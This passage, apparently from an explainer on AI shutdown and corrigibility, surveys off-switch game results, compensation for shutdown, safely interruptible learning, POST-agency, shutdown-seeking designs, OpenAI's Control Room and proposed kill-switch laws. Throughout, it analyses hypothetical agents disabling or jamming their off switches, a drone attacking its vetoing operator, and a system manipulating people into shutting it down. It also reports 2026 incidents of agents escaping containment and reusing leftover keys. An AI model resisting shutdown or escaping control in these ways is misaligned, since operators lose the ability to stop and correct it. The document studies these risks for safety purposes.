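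Giving the human more information can make the assistant ask less often. Suppose she couldn't see the version either. She would approve everything, because the four payoffs average +0.5, and the assistant would lose nothing by always asking. Once she can see the version, she refuses when it is 1.0. That also blocks the older code in the one case where it would have worked, so the assistant now gains by not asking about that code. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can ask less often when the human gets more information, and also when the AI itself gets less.

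Better communication solves this game. If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, she would approve only the two good combinations and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the AI can pass on everything it has observed, the human can make every decision without loss. But they also prove that limited communication can reduce deference. An agent that has read thousands of files can't fit them all into a notice, so most real communication is limited.

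The assistant avoids the switch only when doing so benefits the human by her own standards, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. But an administrator who finds that an agent ran some code without asking can't easily tell whether it had a good reason or a bad objective.

### Compensation for being stopped

Other designs don't require the system to share the human's goals. Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examined a system that gets compensation whenever a person presses the button. The amount equals what the system expects to lose:

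compensation = E[U_normal | not pressed] − E[U_shutdown | pressed]

The system ordinarily scores outcomes with U_normal, but uses U_shutdown after someone presses the button. Suppose the system gets 10 points for finishing a task and 0 for shutting down, and loses 1 point if it disables the button. Suppose also that the chance of someone pressing the button is 50%.

| Compensation for shutdown | Score if it leaves the button alone | Score if it disables the button |
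| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 14 | 12 | 9 |

With compensation of 7, the system still disables the button. With 14, it doesn't disable the button but would score more by getting someone to press it. The drone that earned points for vetoed strikes had the same problem. The formula avoids it by setting the compensation at exactly 10, provided the system's expectations are accurate.

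As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result, such a system can at best be indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. A small difference in score can overturn this indifference. Suppose the button's wire comes loose and repairing it would lower the system's score from 10 to 9. The system would leave the wire loose. It would also cut a working wire if this saved a little time on the task. Soares and colleagues also recognised that the system has no reason to make sure that any agents it builds will shut down.

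### Learning that ignores interruptions

A system that learns by trial and error may start to avoid interruptions even if nobody gave it a reason to plan against them. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong illustrate this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more valuable, but whenever it rains, a person has to stop the robot and bring it in.

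Suppose a robot earns 6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 10 for fetching them from outside, but its owner interrupts the fetching when it rains, which is half the time. Trips outside then earn only 5 points on average, so the robot may learn to stay indoors. The owner wanted it to fetch boxes whenever the weather allowed and didn't intend the interruptions to teach it otherwise.

Whether the robot learns this depends on the algorithm. Two standard algorithms estimate the value of an action from the reward *r* and the value Q of what comes next:

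Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a)

Here s′ is the next situation. Sarsa uses a′, the next action the robot takes, even if a person forced it. Its estimate for going outside therefore settles near 5. Q-learning uses the best action available in that situation, whether or not the robot takes it, so its estimate settles near 10. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense and that Sarsa becomes so after a small change. They assume, among other things, that the robot keeps exploring and that interruptions leave it enough chances to learn.

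The guarantee covers only the behavior that the learning algorithm eventually converges to. A system that plans with a model of its surroundings can still predict that a person will stop it and work out how to prevent it. The usual reinforcement learning methods for language models learn mainly from the actions the model actually takes, so in this respect they are more like Sarsa than Q-learning.

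### No preference between shorter and longer runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a short run with 40 points to a short run with 30, but has no preference between a short run and a long one. He argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) that, under some further conditions, the agent will choose as if its actions could not change the chances of different run lengths.

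Suppose the drone can jam its own off switch, but jamming takes time and costs it a few points however long the mission lasts.

| | Leave the switch alone | Jam the switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an early stop | 50% | 10% |
| Score if stopped early | 35 | 33 |
| Score for a full mission | 70 | 66 |
| Average for an ordinary agent | 52.5 | 62.7 |
| Average if the agent treats both lengths as equally likely | 52.5 | 49.5 |

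An ordinary agent jams the off switch because this makes it more likely to complete its mission. Thornley's agent doesn't count that benefit, so jamming has only a downside and the agent leaves the switch alone. Its designers don't have to calculate the right reward to compensate it for being shut down, as some other designs require.

But the design's guarantee about shutdown doesn't cover overrides, so it doesn't protect the operator. If the drone kills the operator who vetoes 30% of its strikes, it scores 50 instead of 35 in a short mission and 100 instead of 70 in a full one. Because the drone gains at every mission length, having no preference between lengths doesn't stop it from attacking.

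Thornley and colleagues first tried the idea on simple agents that collected coins in small grid worlds and could press a button to delay their own shutdown. The reward for a run shrank each time the agent repeated a run length it had already chosen, so the agent earned most by varying the length of its runs and collecting coins efficiently in each one. The agents learned to do both. In 2026 the researchers extended the method to larger neural networks and language models, and found that the behaviour carried over to situations outside the training set.

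This evidence is encouraging but early. Choosing at random between a long and a short run in a puzzle is fairly different from leaving a real off switch alone when a valuable task is at stake.

### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving a system the final goal of being shut down. To get useful work from it, designers would let it reach that goal only by completing a task. If the system became capable enough to get around its restrictions, it would switch itself off. This would be a much better failure than most, and it would warn the developers that the system had become dangerous.

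Because people can also switch it off, a system whose goal is to be switched off might threaten someone or cause damage to make them press the button. The drone that earned 12 points for each vetoed strike had a milder version of this incentive. Goldstein and Robinson discuss this risk of manipulation. It seems to be the main weakness of the idea, because the most alarming behaviour would be the most effective way for the system to get itself switched off.

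### What has to stop

All these designs depend on giving a system the right objective, beliefs or training, whereas a switch that the system can't reach does not. OpenAI has built something like this for its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system of that name tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training and evaluation, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

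Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails, whereas a lost shutdown command usually leaves a system running. An agent that crashed Control Room would therefore stop itself along with everything else. It would still gain by breaking the connection while making Control Room appear healthy, so the guarantee depends on agents being unable to forge the signal that Control Room is working.

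An agent that acts every ten seconds can take three more actions in 35 seconds. Stopping a model's output doesn't undo those actions or stop programs that the model has already started. If the storage agent has scheduled a job that deletes files, the job will keep deleting them. Similarly, in July, agents used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

Numbers are a problem too. Suppose an operator tries to stop 700 agents, and the command works on each of them 99.9% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 700 stop is

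0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

so about half the time at least one agent keeps running. A central system that can see every job should do better than this, because staff can check what is still running and try again. They can't do this for a job that isn't on the list.

A deployed model may have copies in many places. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that large models run in data centres around the world, which engineers build to avoid single points of failure. The developer may not control all of these data centres. The features that keep a service running through a fire or a power cut also make it harder to stop on purpose. If a developer has published a model's weights, its off switch can't stop the copies that other people run.

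A deployer can make stopping easier before anything goes wrong. For example, it could give the storage agent passwords that expire after an hour unless a person or a trusted program renews them. Anything the shutdown missed would then lose access within the hour, even if nobody found it. This works like an approval rule for staying in operation. Expiry doesn't help if the agent has already used its access to create its own password, so the deployer has good reason to prevent the agent from creating one.

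### Stopping without a safe state

Some systems are safe to stop only at certain moments. If the storage agent moves a file by deleting the original before it has finished writing the copy, stopping it halfway destroys the file. The deployer can prevent this by changing the order of the steps. If the agent writes the copy, checks it and only then deletes the original, a complete copy will remain no matter when it is stopped.

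A flying drone is harder to stop safely. It can circle at a safe height only until it runs out of fuel, so its safe state has to be a landing, and it needs enough control left to land. A system that balances a power grid or keeps a patient breathing may have no safe state of its own. It can stop safely only when something else takes over, such as a person or a simple fallback controller, so what the off switch can guarantee depends on how well the replacement works.

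The replacement also affects when it makes sense to press the switch. Suppose switching off a grid controller would certainly cut power to 10,000 homes, while leaving it on carries a risk *q* that it cuts power to 200,000. Counting only homes, the operator should press if

200,000*q* > 10,000

which means a risk above 5%. An operator who thinks there is a 3% chance of disaster would be right to leave the controller on, although 3% is a lot. If a fallback controller reduces the cost of switching off to 500 homes, the threshold drops to 0.25%. Building a good fallback therefore makes the switch more useful even if nobody improves the switch itself.

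Control Room's rule of stopping everything when in doubt suits research jobs, because interrupting a training run mostly wastes time and money. The same rule would be dangerous in the grid controller.

### Will anyone press it?

People have reasons to hesitate to shut a system down even when doing so is safe. A shutdown causes immediate losses, largely for the organisation that orders it, while the harm it prevents is uncertain and may fall on others. Those losses are greater if the system has made itself indispensable, which is one of the forms of influence that Clark describes.

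OpenAI's actions in 2026 give some idea of how this works in practice. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI announced this on 18 August and said the new security work had come at "great cost" and delayed its research. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

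*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent got out again on 20 September. The agent reached an outside chatbot through the internet's address system and ran for about two and a half hours after the alert. Stan reports that OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff had to end it by hand.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* describes the second pause, which covered training, evaluations and any use of the company's most capable models with tools. OpenAI decided never to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with better alignment. It said it would restart the rest only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further against simulated attacks.

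These pauses show that a leading company will stop valuable work, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence that it will stop in time, since both came after agents had escaped. Kahn takes the September escape as a sign that the improvements after July weren't enough. That seems right about containment, though the response was much faster than in the summer, when it took about ten weeks.

OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The company sets the conditions for restarting and judges whether it has met them, so outsiders have to trust that it will be as strict when a pause becomes more expensive.

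Control Room would have made little difference on 20 September if staff had taken just as long to decide. Its 35-second limit starts when someone decides to intervene, and most of the delay that day came between the alert and the end of the run. An automatic stop does more to reduce that delay. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically halts the work if monitoring detects that a model has got online, so no one has to decide during an emergency whether stopping is worthwhile. But the company had expected an automatic stop in September too, so the new one needs regular testing.

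Hesitation would also be less dangerous if developers needed a reason to continue, not just a reason to stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If the reviewers couldn't agree, the run would wait. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it would be hard to make the arguments as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors.

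### Who should hold the switch in law?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to provide a stop button, but the article doesn't apply yet. In the United States, the attack on Hugging Face led to several proposals that differ on who should be able to use the switch. Stan describes where they stood in late September 2026.

| Measure | Who could order a shutdown | Status in late September 2026 |
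| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | The secretary of Homeland Security, who could also order a system to slow down | Introduced in the House in July |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | The companies | Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September |
| California executive order (Newsom) | Not settled: officials are to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works | Signed on 18 September |

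There is a reasonable case for giving the off switch to either the company or a government official. The company has the logs and the staff, and can act within seconds, but it loses money on every unnecessary stop. An official doesn't bear that cost and so may be more willing to use the switch, but would depend on the company for most of the evidence and might not understand what else would stop working. A law could let either of them order a shutdown. This would make it less likely that nobody acts when a shutdown is needed, but it would also make false alarms more likely and give an attacker two sets of people to impersonate.

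A company ordered to shut down a model can do so only for the copies it controls. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, had the same limit. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but only when the models were under their control.

Federal action looked unlikely in September. Condon reports that President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes", though he had agreed with China's president to share information on AI dangers. California's order may therefore have the most practical effect, particularly its instruction to check regularly that the switch works. A useful check would stop a large group of working agents without warning the staff on duty. It would time the whole response from the first alert and then search for anything still running.
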